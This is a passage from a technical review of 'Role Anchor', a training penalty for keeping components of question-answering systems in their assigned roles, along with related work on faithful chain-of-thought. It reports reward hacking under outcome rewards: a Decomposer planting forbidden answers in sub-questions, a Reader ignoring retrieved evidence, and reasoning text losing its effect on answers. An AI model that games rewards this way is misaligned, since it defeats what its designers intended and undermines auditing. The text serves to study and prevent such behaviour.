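|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 21% | 13% | 0 | 0 |
| Both rise, role prompt keeps its effect | 60% | 46% | 0 | 0.32 |
| Both rise, role prompt loses its effect | 60% | 60% | 0.08 | 0.61 |
| Only neutral planting rises | 60% | 13% | 0.75 | 0 |
| Only role-prompted planting falls | 21% | 5% | 0.27 | 0.04 |

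A KL penalty would discourage the rise to 46% that Role Anchor allows. But it would also discourage the invented Reader's improvement from 75% to 92.3%, which has a divergence of 0.10 and a Role Anchor loss of zero.

The fourth row is also odd because its Decomposer has the largest Role Anchor loss in the table, yet behaves exactly as before under the role prompt, the only prompt that users of the system encounter. A developer who saw the loss rise during training therefore couldn't conclude that the component was abandoning its role.

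Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Preserving Pretrained CFG Structure in RL for Diffusion Models*, compared a KL penalty with one based on a prompt's effect. They studied image generators that turn random noise into a picture in many small steps. Classifier-free guidance makes such pictures sharper and closer to the prompt. When the team trained a model by reinforcement learning, its predictions changed in a direction that was, on average, about 93.5 degrees from the direction of guidance. The two directions were almost perpendicular, so the training did almost nothing to strengthen the prompt's effect.

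Their remedy pushes the model's predictions in the direction that the frozen model gives for the prompt's effect. They added it to a weak KL penalty and compared the result with the weak penalty alone and with one 100 times stronger. These are the scores for a model called Z-Image, trained on a reward for drawing the requested objects correctly:

| Penalty | Reward | Match to prompt | Visual quality |
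|---|---|---|---|
| Weak KL | 0.938 | 79.8 | 67.6 |
| Strong KL | 0.952 | 83.3 | 64.7 |
| Weak KL plus prompt effect | 0.960 | 83.1 | 74.7 |

With three other rewards, the combined penalty scored 1% to 3% below weak KL on the reward but higher on the quality measures. It made less difference on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, where ordinary training already kept the change pointing partly in the direction of guidance.

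These results support Cao and colleagues' idea that preserving a prompt's effect can matter more than staying close to the old model in general. However, Zheng and colleagues take the direction of that effect entirely from the frozen model, while one side of Role Anchor's comparison is the trained model's own neutral predictions, which can drift. A language-model version of the image method would avoid the weakness in the two-option example.

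### The proposition covers all tokens, the code five

Proposition 1 assumes that the loss covers every token the model could write, so computing it on only five tokens leaves another gap. Researchers have studied this gap in distillation, where a small "student" model learns to imitate a larger "teacher". To save memory, developers often compare the two models only on the teacher's most likely tokens, rescaling those tokens' probabilities to sum to 1.

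Khanbayov and Kurban (2026), in *The Gradient That Top-k Distillation Never Computes*, prove that the resulting loss depends only on the relative probabilities of the retained tokens, so it does not penalise a shift of probability to the other tokens. In their example, which retains four of twelve tokens, the total probability of the other eight rises from 20% to 60% while the loss stays at zero.

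The same algebra applies to Role Anchor while its five tokens stay fixed. If training cuts the probability of all five by the same factor under the role prompt, their utilities fall by equal amounts, so centring removes the change. The lost probability goes to tokens that the penalty doesn't cover.

Role Anchor has some protection because it chooses the five tokens afresh from the current model, so the penalty covers any token that becomes likely enough to join the set. A token outside the set can have a probability of at most one in six, because the five in the set are at least as likely. A frequent shortcut could therefore escape the penalty only if it were spread over many different tokens. In one comparison by Khanbayov and Kurban, the mismatch in outside probability was 0.200 when the retained set included the student's own top tokens, compared with 0.327 when the teacher alone chose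 the set.

The shift can sharply reduce accuracy. In *Tail-Aware Top-k On-Policy Distillation*, Huang and Wei (2026) trained three students on the teacher's 16 most likely tokens, and the probability outside those tokens rose steadily in all three. In one run, accuracy on a set of mathematics problems fell from above 70% to below 20% as the outside probability grew from near zero to about 70%. Adding an entry for the total probability of all other tokens fixed this, and final accuracy on those problems was 77.9% instead of 68.8%. Role Anchor could include a similar sixth entry.

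A result from reinforcement learning is only partly reassuring, because it used a different penalty from Role Anchor's. In *EMA Policy Gradient*, Zhang and Ba (2026) trained a model to answer questions with a search engine, using a KL penalty computed on 32 tokens. Ignoring all other tokens barely affected average accuracy, which was 42.2% instead of 42.3%. But their penalty, unlike Role Anchor's, still rises if the 32 tokens lose probability as a group, because they didn't rescale the probabilities or subtract an average.

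Unlike distillation, Role Anchor has an outcome reward as well as a penalty. Stray tokens that lead to wrong answers lower that reward, so the gap matters mainly for shortcuts that lead to correct answers.

### The reference limits what the penalty can preserve

The original Decomposer, which serves as the frozen reference, put answers in 13% of its sub-questions despite the ban. Role Anchor uses the ban's effect on this original model as its target. The loss would therefore also penalise a Decomposer that came to follow the ban better, because it squares the difference from the target and so ignores its direction.

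In the last row of the table for the simplified Decomposer, planting under the role prompt falls to 5% and the loss is 0.27. That is more than three times the loss when the role prompt no longer has an effect and planting reaches 60% under both prompts. The Decomposer can plant less under the role prompt without a penalty only if it also plants less under the neutral prompt.

Developers who want better adherence than the reference shows would have to improve the reference before reinforcement learning, for example by fine-tuning it on good decompositions. They could also apply the penalty only when the role prompt's effect weakens, but this would not address planting that spreads to both prompts.

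### Where the method applies and what it costs to run

Role Anchor requires the model's token probabilities under both prompts, a frozen reference, and trainable parameters. This rules out models available only through a company's interface, search tools that only match words, and systems in which the developer tunes the prompt instead of the model. The role must also be in a prompt that the developer can swap for a neutral one. If a component's role came from fine-tuning alone, its predictions under the two prompts might hardly differ, leaving little difference for the penalty to preserve.

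Cao and colleagues suggest that the idea could extend beyond language models, for instance to a robot controller that receives its goal as an input, but they haven't tried this.

Role Anchor needs only modest extra computing resources. Cao and colleagues trained small add-on sets of weights instead of whole models, so the reference required only a frozen copy of the add-on. Each training step needs two extra passes through the reference, one for each prompt. Training took about 22% longer for the Reader's system and 18% longer for the Decomposer's, where a run on one graphics processor increased from about 4 hours to 4.7.

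## What Role Anchor cost in two question-answering systems

Role Anchor lowered final accuracy in both systems Cao and colleagues trained, by 6.7 percentage points in one and 25.3 in the other. They trained each system three times with the penalty and three times without it, using a different random seed each time, and compared average accuracy after the ninth of ten passes through the training questions. They didn't compare Role Anchor with a KL penalty or early stopping, so the results don't show whether either of these cruder methods would have done as well.

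The Reader's system answers yes/no questions from HotpotQA, a collection of questions that crowd workers wrote about pairs of Wikipedia paragraphs. *HotpotQA* (2018) gives "Are Iron Maiden and AC/DC from the same country?" as an example of a question that requires both paragraphs. In this system, one Qwen2.5 model with 3 billion parameters writes a search query, a word-matching search engine fetches passages, and a second model of the same size, the Reader, answers. The Decomposer's system answers questions from MuSiQue, a collection of multi-step questions made by joining simpler ones. The test sets had 176 questions for the Reader's system and 200 for the Decomposer's.

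| Measure | Without penalty | With Role Anchor |
|---|---|---|
| Reader's system: final accuracy | 44.7% | 38.0% |
| Reader follows swapped evidence | 58.9% | 86.9% |
| Reader answers correctly from an unrelated passage | 18.7% | 3.0% |
| Decomposer's system: final accuracy | 55.0% | 29.7% |
| Sub-questions with a planted answer | 59.6% | 14.3% |
| Decomposer's system: accuracy with passages removed | 5.0% | 8.0% |

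The Reader's loss of 6.7 points is only about 12 questions out of 176. If two systems with these accuracies were tested on separate sets of 176 questions, the difference between their scores would have a standard error (the typical size of a chance error) of about 5.2 points. The real comparison is probably more precise, because both versions answered the same questions and the scores are averages over three runs. Even so, the true loss could be close to zero or twice the measured loss. Chance is much less likely to explain the other main differences, since the Decomposer's system lost 51 questions out of 200 and the Reader gained about 49 out of 176 on swapped evidence.

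### A slow decline and a sudden one

Without the penalty, the Reader's score on swapped evidence fell gradually throughout training, from 86% to 54% in the team's description and 58.9% in their table. The starting score was well above the original model's 65.9%, so the earlier supervised fine-tuning had made the Reader much better at following passages. Reinforcement learning without Role Anchor undid that improvement, while training with Role Anchor preserved it.

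The share of the Decomposer's sub-questions with planted answers rose from 14% to 60% over training, tripling within a single epoch after epoch 4. In all three runs, the share rose by a factor of two to five. A rate of 60% may be close to the maximum, because the first sub-question in a list usually has no earlier answer to plant.

Cao and colleagues suggest that training commits to the shortcut quickly once it has discovered it. However, the original Decomposer already planted answers in 13% of its sub-questions, so there was little to discover. A simple model produces the same acceleration. Suppose the Decomposer plants an answer with probability $p$, and planting raises the chance of success by $\Delta$. Following the gradient of the expected reward changes the log-odds of planting in proportion to $\Delta\,p(1-p)$. A small change in log-odds changes $p$ itself by a further factor of $p(1-p)$,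 so

$$\text{speed of change in } p \;\propto\; \Delta\,p^2(1-p)^2$$

Planting therefore spreads 4.3 times as fast at 50% as at 14%. The model may also explain why the Reader drifted more slowly. Planting helps on almost any question that is too hard for the Solver, so $\Delta$ is large. Ignoring the passages helps only when the search has failed, and it hurts on some other questions.

### How much of the Reader's loss is refusal

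The accuracy score counts an error whenever the Reader reports that the passages don't support an answer, even if the search failed and the role prompt called for that reply. Cao and colleagues put the chance level at 50.6%, which matches the score of a Reader that gives the same answer to all 176 questions and gets 89 right. Both versions scored below that, so refusals, or other replies that are neither yes nor no, must be common in both.

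The published figures allow a rough estimate of how much accuracy is lost to refusals. Given an unrelated passage, the Reader was right 18.7% of the time without the penalty and 3.0% with it, a difference of 15.7 points. If a failed search affects the Reader as an unrelated passage does, then a system whose searches fail on a share $q$ of questions loses $15.7 \times q$ points through those questions alone. The rest of each system's accuracy must come from questions where the search worked.

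| Searches that fail | Accuracy when the search works, no penalty | Accuracy when the search works, Role Anchor | Loss from failed searches |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 47.6% | 41.9% | 1.6 points |
| 20% | 51.2% | 46.8% | 3.1 points |
| 43% | 64.3% | 64.4% | 6.8 points |
| 58% | 80.6% | 86.3% | 9.1 points |

If 43% of searches fail, refusals account for the entire loss. If more than 43% fail, the penalised Reader does better than the unpenalised one when it has the right passages.

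Other work on the same questions is consistent with a wide range of failure rates. *HotpotQA* reports that word-matching search put only 39% of the needed paragraphs in its top two results and 56% in its top ten. But those figures cover all question types, and comparison questions are easier to search for because they usually name both things being compared. *Learning to Retrieve Reasoning Paths over Wikipedia Graph for Question Answering* (2019) reports that a neural retriever found all the needed paragraphs for 90.6% of comparison questions.

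The Reader's results favour the lower rows of the table. In the top two rows, the penalised Reader would be right less than half the time when given the right passages, yet it was right 86.9% of the time when the team gave it swapped ones. For it to reach even 50%, about a quarter of searches must fail, and refusals would then account for 4 of the 6.7 points. The estimate could still be wrong, because the swapped passages may be easier to read than ordinary ones (in the team's example, the one about Mount Diablo just reads "Located in Nevada") and a failed search may still return something useful. Counting refusals separately for successful and failed searches would settle how many of the 6.7 points come from refusals.

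*In RAG We Trust?* (Fasolino, 2026) found a loss of similar size without any training. A Llama model with 8 billion parameters answered 83.7% of questions correctly from memory, but only 77.6% when told to answer only from retrieved passages. The drop came from questions for which the search had not found the answer. Asked which team Kaepernick played for, the model answered "San Francisco 49ers" from memory, but "Not enough information" when limited to the passages. Given irrelevant passages, it refused to answer all 147 times. The study used only 37 distinct questions, but it shows that a model can lose about six percentage points of accuracy just by obeying an instruction like the Reader's.

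The answers lost this way may not have been worth much. If the unpenalised Reader's guesses after a failed search are right half the time, it adds one wrong answer for every right one, but accuracy counts only the right ones. An operator who prefers a refusal to a wrong answer might therefore prefer the penalised system even on the original documents. *TruthRL* (2025) found that penalising refusals in training made a model hallucinate more, rewarding them made it refuse too often, and scoring them neutrally worked best.

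### Whether the Reader turned to memory

Cao and colleagues conclude that the unpenalised Reader came to rely on memory, but the swap test alone doesn't establish this. They describe 50.6% as the score of a Reader that ignores the passages, but a Reader that ignored them and remembered every fact would score zero, because each swap reverses the right answer. A fall from 86% towards 50% could also come from guessing, or from increasingly giving the same answer regardless of the question.

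The outcome reward encourages guessing, because a guess on a yes/no question is right about half the time, while a refusal always scores zero. A Reader could therefore learn to stop refusing without learning to use its memory.

Cao and colleagues also take the Reader's 18.7% score with unrelated passages as confirmation that it answers from memory. But the original model scored 20.5% on the same test with the same role prompt. The Reader may have come to rely more on memory during reinforcement learning if fine-tuning had first lowered that score, but they don't report the score after fine-tuning.

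A clearer test would give the Reader the original passages directly and compare its accuracy with its score on the swapped ones. A Reader relying on memory would score higher on the original passages, since its memory would match them and contradict the swapped ones, whereas random guessing would produce no such gap. *Do Senior Agents Do Their Job?* (Su, 2026) shows why such controls matter. Su changed the material that subordinate agents passed to a senior agent and measured how the senior agent's output responded. Prompts that spelled out the senior agent's duties reduced its failures but also changed its behaviour in the control conditions.

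Other search models trained on outcome rewards also make incomplete use of what they retrieve. *Beyond Correctness* (2025) measured how faithfully such models' reasoning followed the retrieved text on HotpotQA, and the best model tested scored only 0.586. The models often started their next search without reasoning about the documents they had just found. The scores come from finished models, so they don't show whether training caused the problem.

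### How much of the Decomposer's gain disappeared

The Decomposer's system started at about 24% accuracy. Reinforcement learning added 31.0 points without the penalty and 5.7 with it, so the penalty removed 82% of the average gain. Cao and colleagues report 86%, plus or minus 19, "across seeds", which is presumably the average of three percentages, one for each seed. That average weights every seed equally, while the 82% figure gives more weight to seeds with larger gains.

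These invented results reproduce all of the published figures:

| Seed | Gain without penalty | Gain with Role Anchor | Share of gain lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 points | −1 point | 105% |
| B | 31 points | 4 points | 87% |
| C | 42 points | 14 points | 67% |
| Average | 31 points | 5.7 points | 86% |

The actual results may differ from this example, but when the average of the seeds' percentages is higher than the pooled figure, seeds with smaller gains tended to lose a larger share of them. If the 19 is a standard deviation, as in this example, a conventional 95% confidence interval for three seeds runs from about 39% to 133%. A figure above 100% means the system ended up less accurate than it started. It is therefore safer to say that most of the gain disappeared than to treat 86% as precise.

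The 86% figure also depends on which models are paired. Cao and colleagues chose a very weak Solver, partly to increase the pressure to drift. They give no comparable percentage for the Reader's system.

No replication of either experiment seemed to have been published by early December 2026. The closest independent test of the Decomposer's shortcut came out earlier and had a very different result. In *One Refiner to Unlock Them All*, Zhou, Cheng and colleagues (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter model, the Refiner, to rewrite mathematics questions so that other models could solve them more easily. The Refiner could cheat by putting the answer in the rewritten question. A separate model therefore measured how predictable the right answer was before and after rewriting, and training penalised the Refiner if the answer had become much more predictable.

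Removing this penalty lowered final accuracy. These are the results on GSM-Plus, a set of school mathematics problems:

| Model solving the problems | No Refiner | Refiner trained without leak penalty | Refiner trained with leak penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 45.3% | 59.4% | 61.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 67.2% | 70.1% | 71.8% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 81.8% | 83.8% | 85.4% |

Without the penalty, accuracy on validation questions rose quickly at first but declined later in training. A short experiment could therefore have suggested that leaking answers helped.

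The Refiner had a much better chance than the Decomposer of succeeding without leaking the answer. It first learned from 6,144 examples of good rewrites. When every attempt at a question failed, the training used a stronger solver the next time, so that a good rewrite was more likely to earn a reward. Removing this matching of solvers to questions lowered scores more than removing the leak penalty did, and cut the smallest model's score from 61.6% to 54.9%. The Refiner also had no passages to copy an answer from, so it had to solve a problem before it could leak the solution. Repeating Cao and colleagues' experiment with Solvers of several sizes could show how much of their 25-point loss comes from the weak Solver.

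Their use of separate trainable weights for each component may also have made drift easier. *From Solver Feedback to Faithful Plans* (2026) describes models that translate planning problems into a formal language for a solver. Models trained only on the solver's feedback took many shortcuts, such as writing an easier goal than the one requested. The paper's method has several roles share one underlying model, and its analysis suggests that fully separate models leave more ways to satisfy the solver without translating the problem correctly.

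### Two meanings of "not genuine"

Cao and colleagues argue that final accuracy can badly overstate how much a system has "genuinely learned". This means something different for each system.

The Decomposer took its planted answers from the passages, and they helped the system get questions right. When the team removed the passages, accuracy fell to 5%. If a name in a document changed, the Decomposer would presumably copy the new one. The objection to planting answers is that the designer forbade it, and how much that matters depends on the designer's reason.

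Auditing is a good reason to penalise planting, but speed is a weaker one. Planting can let Solvers work in parallel, although Cao and colleagues say it defeats the purpose of dividing work among parallel Solvers. Without planting, a sub-question containing "#1" can't start until the Solver has answered the first one, so the chain has to run in order. Once the Decomposer has written in "Pecos County, Texas", the later sub-questions can all run at once.

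Cost is also a doubtful reason here, since the large model reads the passages and writes sub-questions either way. If it can already find the answers, the developer might do better to drop the Solver. Cao and colleagues don't report the natural comparison, which is the 7-billion-parameter model answering the questions alone.

The gain seems likely to carry over to a new Solver, since almost any model can copy a name. The Refiner trained without a leak penalty still helped the 72-billion-parameter model, which was not involved in its training. Unfamiliar tasks may be a bigger problem. *Solver-Aware Decompositions for Programming-by-Example* (2026) describes a system in which one model proposes intermediate goals and another writes a program to reach each one. When the first model was trained only on the second one's success, without a term that kept it close to correct examples, it found degenerate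 goals that partly worked on the training tasks. With those goals, the system solved fewer than 20% of the test tasks. That test result comes from a single run, but the accuracy of the proposed goals also fell to between 2% and 9% early in training. With the term included, it reached 75% to 80%.

For the Reader, the accuracy gain lasts only while the old facts hold. On questions whose answers have changed, the penalised Reader is 28.0 points better, going by the swap test. On the original questions, its system is 6.7 points worse. If the search always found the updated passage, Role Anchor would therefore pay off once the share of questions with changed answers exceeded

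$$\frac{6.7}{6.7 + 28.0} \approx 19\%$$

The threshold would be lower for an operator who considers a wrong answer worse than a refusal.

### Raising the penalty strength

Cao and colleagues also trained both systems at several penalty strengths. For the Reader, they tried λ values of 0, 0.02, 0.05 and 0.10. Even the weakest penalty, 0.02, raised the score on swapped evidence from 75% to 90%, and stronger ones added little. Final accuracy was also highest at 0.02, reaching 41%.

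The apparent gain over the unpenalised system's 34% depends on an unusually poor baseline. That system scored well below the 44.7% in the main comparison, and its Reader followed swapped evidence 75% of the time instead of 58.9%. It had gained less accuracy and drifted less, as one would expect if its training had made less progress. Accuracy under the weakest penalty was 3.7 points below 44.7%. The claimed gain of 7 points also amounts to only about 12 questions.

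The baseline may have been one of the three runs in the main comparison. If so, the other two must have averaged 50% accuracy and 51% on swapped evidence to produce the published averages. A Reader that gave the same answer to every question would score about 50% on both. But it would also get about half the questions right with unrelated passages, and the three runs averaged only 18.7% on that test. The two Readers could therefore have been giving one fixed answer only if they still refused when a passage was clearly off topic. Publishing the share of "yes" answers in each run would show whether they did.

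For the Decomposer, Cao and colleagues tried λ values of 0, 0.05, 0.10, 0.50 and 1. Planting fell almost steadily as the penalty grew. Accuracy dipped at λ values between 0.10 and 0.50, then partly recovered to 35% at λ = 1.

Cao and colleagues attribute the recovery to a legitimate strategy that weaker penalties didn't fully bring out. Chance is a serious alternative explanation, because the main comparison also used λ = 1 and averaged 29.7%. Two measurements at the same setting therefore differ by 5.3 points, or about 11 questions, and variation of that size could explain much of the recovery.

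One way to test their explanation would be to continue training the λ = 1 Decomposer at λ = 0.10. If it has found a better strategy, its combined score (reward minus penalty) should start above that of the Decomposer trained throughout at λ = 0.10. If its score doesn't start higher, the recovery was probably noise.

### What the weight updates show

Cao and colleagues also examined how the trainable weights changed, to find out whether Role Anchor redirects learning or merely suppresses it. They compared the direction of the weight change in each epoch with that in the next, using cosine similarity, which is 1 for the same direction, 0 for perpendicular directions and −1 for opposite ones.

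They then defined a "drift direction" as the average update in the unpenalised runs during the epochs when drift was fastest (4 to 6 for the Decomposer and 2 to 6 for the Reader). They measured how closely the updates from both kinds of training matched this direction.

| Cosine similarity | Without penalty | With Role Anchor |
|---|---|---|
| Decomposer: successive updates | 0.36 | 0.07 |
| Reader: successive updates | 0.32 | 0.20 |
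| Decomposer: updates and drift direction | 0.50 | −0.06 |
| Reader: updates and drift direction | 0.22 | 0.006 |

In the unpenalised Decomposer, the similarity of successive updates rose from 0.23 to a peak of 0.55 around epochs 4 and 5, as planting began to rise quickly. Cao and colleagues conclude that Role Anchor turns the updates away from the drift direction while allowing other learning to continue.

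However, they calculated the drift direction from the unpenalised updates, so those updates were bound to match it to some extent. Three arrows of equal length, all perpendicular to one another, share no direction, yet each has a cosine similarity of $1/\sqrt{3}$ (about 0.58) with their average. The contrast between 0.50 and −0.06 is therefore partly a product of the method. A fairer test would calculate the direction from one set of unpenalised runs and compare it with updates from other unpenalised runs that started from the same initial weights.

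The direction may also include more than drift, because during those epochs the unpenalised components were learning everything that raised the reward, including any legitimate skills. A low match with the average of those changes therefore doesn't show that the penalty blocked only the harmful ones.

A near-zero match also cannot distinguish redirected learning from learning that has almost stopped. Cosine similarity ignores the length of the vectors, and a component that is jittering around its starting point will also match the drift direction poorly. The penalised Decomposer fits that description fairly well, since its system gained only 5.7 points and its planting rate hardly moved. Cao and colleagues say that once drift is removed, the model has little consistent direction left to follow, which is in some tension with their suggestion that the same penalty strength led it to a legitimate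 strategy.

They also describe its similarity of 0.07 as nearly indistinguishable from that of random directions. With millions of trainable weights, two random directions would typically have a similarity below 0.001. The updates therefore still shared a weak common direction, which might be genuine learning or slow residual drift.

The case for redirection is stronger for the Reader. Its successive updates kept a similarity of 0.20, and the team reports that its accuracy still improved under the penalty. Reporting the lengths of the updates would show how much the penalty slowed each component. The team could test whether the drift direction causes drift by adding it to the original Decomposer's weights and counting the planted answers.

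## Rewards and constraints on written reasoning

A chain of thought can depart from its role, as the Decomposer did. It is meant to produce the answer, but the model may reach the answer some other way, leaving the text with no effect. Keeping the Decomposer to its role removed most of the accuracy that training had added. Several teams have put similar pressure on written reasoning, but they report little or no loss of accuracy, and some report a gain.

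### Two tests of written reasoning

Yu and colleagues define two scores. *Causal importance* is how much the probability of the model's answer changes when someone cuts the reasoning short. They stop a text of $T$ tokens after each token $k$, make the model answer at once, and record the probability $p_k$ of the answer it gave after the full text. They then average the distance from the full-text probability $p_T$:

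$$\text{causal importance} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{k=1}^{T} \text{JS}(p_k, p_T)$$

JS is the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which is 0 when the two probabilities are equal and reaches log 2, or 0.69, when one is 0 and the other is 1.

Suppose a model multiplies 17 by 24 and answers 408. The table gives the probability of 408 at four points in some invented texts, and the score if the texts are cut only at those points.

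| Text | After a quarter | After half | After three quarters | Full text | Causal importance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer settled before writing | 90% | 90% | 95% | 95% | 0.002 |
| Answer found early, then checked | 10% | 95% | 95% | 95% | 0.11 |
| Answer found gradually | 10% | 10% | 50% | 95% | 0.25 |
| Answer found at the end | 10% | 10% | 10% | 95% | 0.32 |

In the last three rows, the text raises the probability from 10% to 95%, yet the scores range from 0.11 to 0.32. The score depends on both whether the model needed the text and when it reached its answer, so a model that checks its answer afterwards scores lower.

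*Sufficiency* is whether a second model, the verifier, reaches the same answer from the reasoning alone as it does when also given the question. Yu and colleagues delete the final answer wherever it appears in the text, then ask the verifier, GPT-4o-mini, to follow the reasoning to an answer, once with the question and once without it. The text scores 1 if the two answers match and 0 if they don't. "Multiply the two numbers" would normally score 0 because the numbers appear only in the question, while "17 × 20 is 340 and 17 × 4 is 68, so add them" should score 1.

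Neither score requires the reasoning to be valid. In one of the team's examples, the task is to find the area between the graphs of $y = |x|$ and $y = 3 - |x|$. The region is a square with diagonals of length 3, so its area is 4.5. After training, the model described a triangle with a base of 6 and a height of 1.5, which happens to have the same area. A verifier could reach the right answer from that text even though it describes the wrong shape.

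### When the text stops mattering

Yu and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model with an outcome reward on 40 tasks, such as geometry problems, small sudokus and rotating a grid of numbers. The causal importance of the model's written reasoning fell on 19 tasks, and its sufficiency fell on 17. A Llama model they trained on futoshiki, a number puzzle, ended up writing only "reasoning process here", a placeholder copied from its prompt.

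They also trained models to answer the same tasks without reasoning first. On tasks where both scores had ended below 0.15, these models were on average 5.3 points more accurate than the ones that reasoned first. On the remaining tasks, reasoning first raised accuracy by 18 points. So the written reasoning had lost its influence mainly on tasks where it didn't improve accuracy.

The outcome reward alone tended to protect the written reasoning when the model needed it. Causal importance and sufficiency both rose reliably on tasks where training added more than 50 points of accuracy. On the hardest level of MATH, a set of competition problems, accuracy rose from 11% to 56%, causal importance from 0.23 to 0.51 and sufficiency from 0.23 to 0.42.

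This suggests why holding a chain of thought to its role may reduce accuracy less than holding the Decomposer to its role. Planting answers raised the Decomposer's accuracy, so preventing it lowered accuracy. An empty chain of thought brings no such gain. If the model gets the same answers whether its text is useful or empty, a second reward can favour useful text without reducing accuracy.

### Rewarding causal importance and sufficiency

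Yu and colleagues tested this by adding one of the two scores to the outcome reward:

$$\text{reward} = \text{outcome reward} + \alpha \times \text{sufficiency}$$

or the same with causal importance and a weight β. To save computing, they measured causal importance at ten points in the text instead of after every token. A weight of 1.0 worked best in both cases. It raised the score it targeted, usually raised the other one too, and left accuracy close to that of outcome-only training.

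The paper shows the accuracy match as curves and gives no final percentages. Three further runs with the causal importance reward, at a weight of 0.8, also matched outcome-only training by the end, although the outcome-only model learned faster at first. The sufficiency runs were not repeated because the verifier was too expensive.

The rewarded models wrote more concrete steps and more calculations, in less varied language, but the steps weren't always sensible. Asked for the smallest number of swaps that would make a string of ones and zeros alternate, the model trained for sufficiency worked through two options, found that both needed ten changes, and concluded that the answer was −1. On a small sudoku, it still just restated the rules. A reader can at least see the mistake about swaps, whereas the untrained model tends to describe a general plan, which makes any mistake that follows hard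 to see.

### A few examples before reinforcement learning

The added rewards don't teach the model how to do a task, but the same team's other remedy does. They chose eight tasks on which both scores had ended near zero and had a stronger model, OpenAI's o3-mini, write out step-by-step solutions. They then fine-tuned the small model to imitate the reasoning, leaving out the final answers, before starting reinforcement learning with an ordinary outcome reward. These are the approximate scores at the end:

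| Examples imitated first | Causal importance | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.05 | below 0.1 |
| 2 or 8 | 0.18 to 0.28 | 0.45 to 0.5 |
| 64 | 0.4 | 0.65 |
| 512 | 0.4 | 0.75 |

Accuracy levelled off at about 30% without the examples and reached roughly 50% to 63% with the larger sets. Some of that gain presumably came from o3-mini's knowledge of how to solve the puzzles, so it doesn't show that more faithful reasoning raises accuracy by itself. It does show that the starting point matters, because the outcome reward strengthened the link between text and answer instead of weakening it when the model began with a workable method.

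Examples don't always prevent drift, though. Kancheti and colleagues first trained their model on about 45,000 worked examples of reasoning about images, after which 7.4% of its answers contradicted its own reasoning. During 1,000 steps of outcome-only training, accuracy rose from 57.7% to 65.1%, and contradictions rose to 26.1%.

### Minimum standards with moving weights

Kancheti and colleagues' method, Faithful GRPO, keeps the outcome reward and sets three minimum standards. The answer should follow from the reasoning in at least 95% of cases, and at least 95% of the statements about the image should be accurate. Where the training data marks the relevant parts of an image, the regions the model points to should also overlap enough with the marked ones. Language models judge the first two standards, and a geometric formula measures the overlap.

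Each standard $k$ has a weight $\lambda_k$, which starts at 1. After each batch of attempts, the method compares the average score $c_k$ with the threshold $\tau_k$ and adjusts the weight:

$$\lambda_k \leftarrow \lambda_k + 0.05\,(\tau_k - c_k)$$

The weight on consistency can't go below 0 or above 5. If only 75% of a batch is consistent, the weight rises by 0.05 × 0.20 = 0.01. If the whole batch is consistent, it falls by 0.0025, the largest possible decrease, so a weight of 1 takes at least 400 updates to reach zero. The weight can rise much faster than it can fall, because a bad batch can add almost 0.05 in one update.

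The weights then apply to comparisons within each group of attempts. Ordinary GRPO adds up all the rewards for an attempt before comparing it with the rest of the group. Faithful GRPO makes a separate comparison for each score and adds the results afterwards, so a score that varies widely can't drown out one that varies less:

$$A = A_{\text{outcome}} + \sum_k \lambda_k A_k$$

On seven tests of spatial reasoning, contradictions fell to 1.7% and accuracy rose by two points. The share of accurate statements about the images rose from 72.7% to 86.0%. The team also tried simpler ways of using the scores:

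| Training | Accuracy | Answers contradicting the reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome reward only | 65.2% | 26.1% |
| Scores added to the reward | 65.0% | 4.2% |
| Scores multiplied into the reward | 63.5% | 19.6% |
| Separate comparisons, fixed weights | 66.3% | 1.1% |
| Separate comparisons, moving weights | 67.2% | 1.7% |

Adding the scores removed most of the contradictions and lowered accuracy by only 0.2 points, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. Multiplying them did much worse. Kancheti and colleagues say it degraded both accuracy and consistency, but in their figures contradictions fell from 26.1% to 19.6%. The formula may explain the loss of accuracy, because it multiplies the score for a correct answer by the score for consistency. A right answer with contradictory reasoning therefore earns no more for its answer than a wrong one, so the model gets no signal that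 it was right.

The fixed-weight result matters most for explaining why the method works. The team used minimum standards because, when rewards are added together, a model can sacrifice sound reasoning for correct answers. Fixed weights still allow this, yet they nearly eliminated contradictions and raised accuracy by more than a point. Most of the improvement therefore seems to come from comparing each score separately, as the team acknowledges. Adjustable weights raised accuracy by another 0.8 points but left slightly more contradictions.

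The comparison is imperfect because the versions that added or multiplied scores left out the judge's score for statements about the image. When consistency was its only standard, Faithful GRPO reached 66.2% accuracy with a contradiction rate of 0.5%.

### Where the extra accuracy came from

Kancheti and colleagues give a single score for each method, so chance is hard to rule out as the source of the two-point average gain. However, the gains are concentrated where one would expect if contradictions had been causing errors. Under outcome-only training, contradictions were most common on two of the seven tests, MindCube (57%) and OmniSpatial (44%). Scores on these two rose by 7.6 and 3.9 points, which accounts for more than four fifths of the average gain. Scores fell slightly on two of the other tests.

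Contradictions between a model's reasoning and its answer could cause errors if the reasoning is right more often than the answer. Huang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Answer-Consistent Chain-of-Thought Reinforcement Learning for Multi-modal Large Language Models*, found this pattern in an existing model, Video-R1. On a set of multiple-choice questions about videos, it combined correct reasoning with a wrong answer 18.4% of the time and flawed reasoning with a right answer only 2.5% of the time. If its answers had always followed its reasoning, it would have been about 16 percentage points more accurate.

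To address this, they shuffle the options after the model has answered and ask it to choose again using the same written reasoning. A model that reasoned its way to "the red car" should pick the red car wherever it appears in the list, while one that had learned to favour option C will often change its answer. Training with a reward for stable, correct choices raised average accuracy by 2.2 points on three video tests and by 1.5 points on two mathematics tests.

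*GRPO-CARE* (Chen, Ge and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar result on videos of everyday activities. Correct answers earned a bonus if a slowly updated copy of the model assigned the answer a high probability given the reasoning. On the paper's hardest test, accuracy rose from 46.7% to 53.4%, but 4.6 of those 6.7 points came from dropping a KL penalty, which leaves about two points for the bonus, much as in the other two studies.

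More consistent models weren't always more accurate. In one variant, the copy wrote out an answer from the reasoning, and the bonus depended on whether that answer was right. The resulting model had the most consistent reasoning, at 86.4%, but scored only 49.4% on the hardest test. Chen and colleagues blame randomness in the copy's answers.

In the study by Kancheti and colleagues, the original Qwen model scored 64.2% when it answered immediately and 59.7% when asked to reason first. Outcome-only training raised the score with reasoning to 65.2%, only one point above the original model's score without reasoning. The minimum standards increased that advantage to three points.

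### Why only correct answers count

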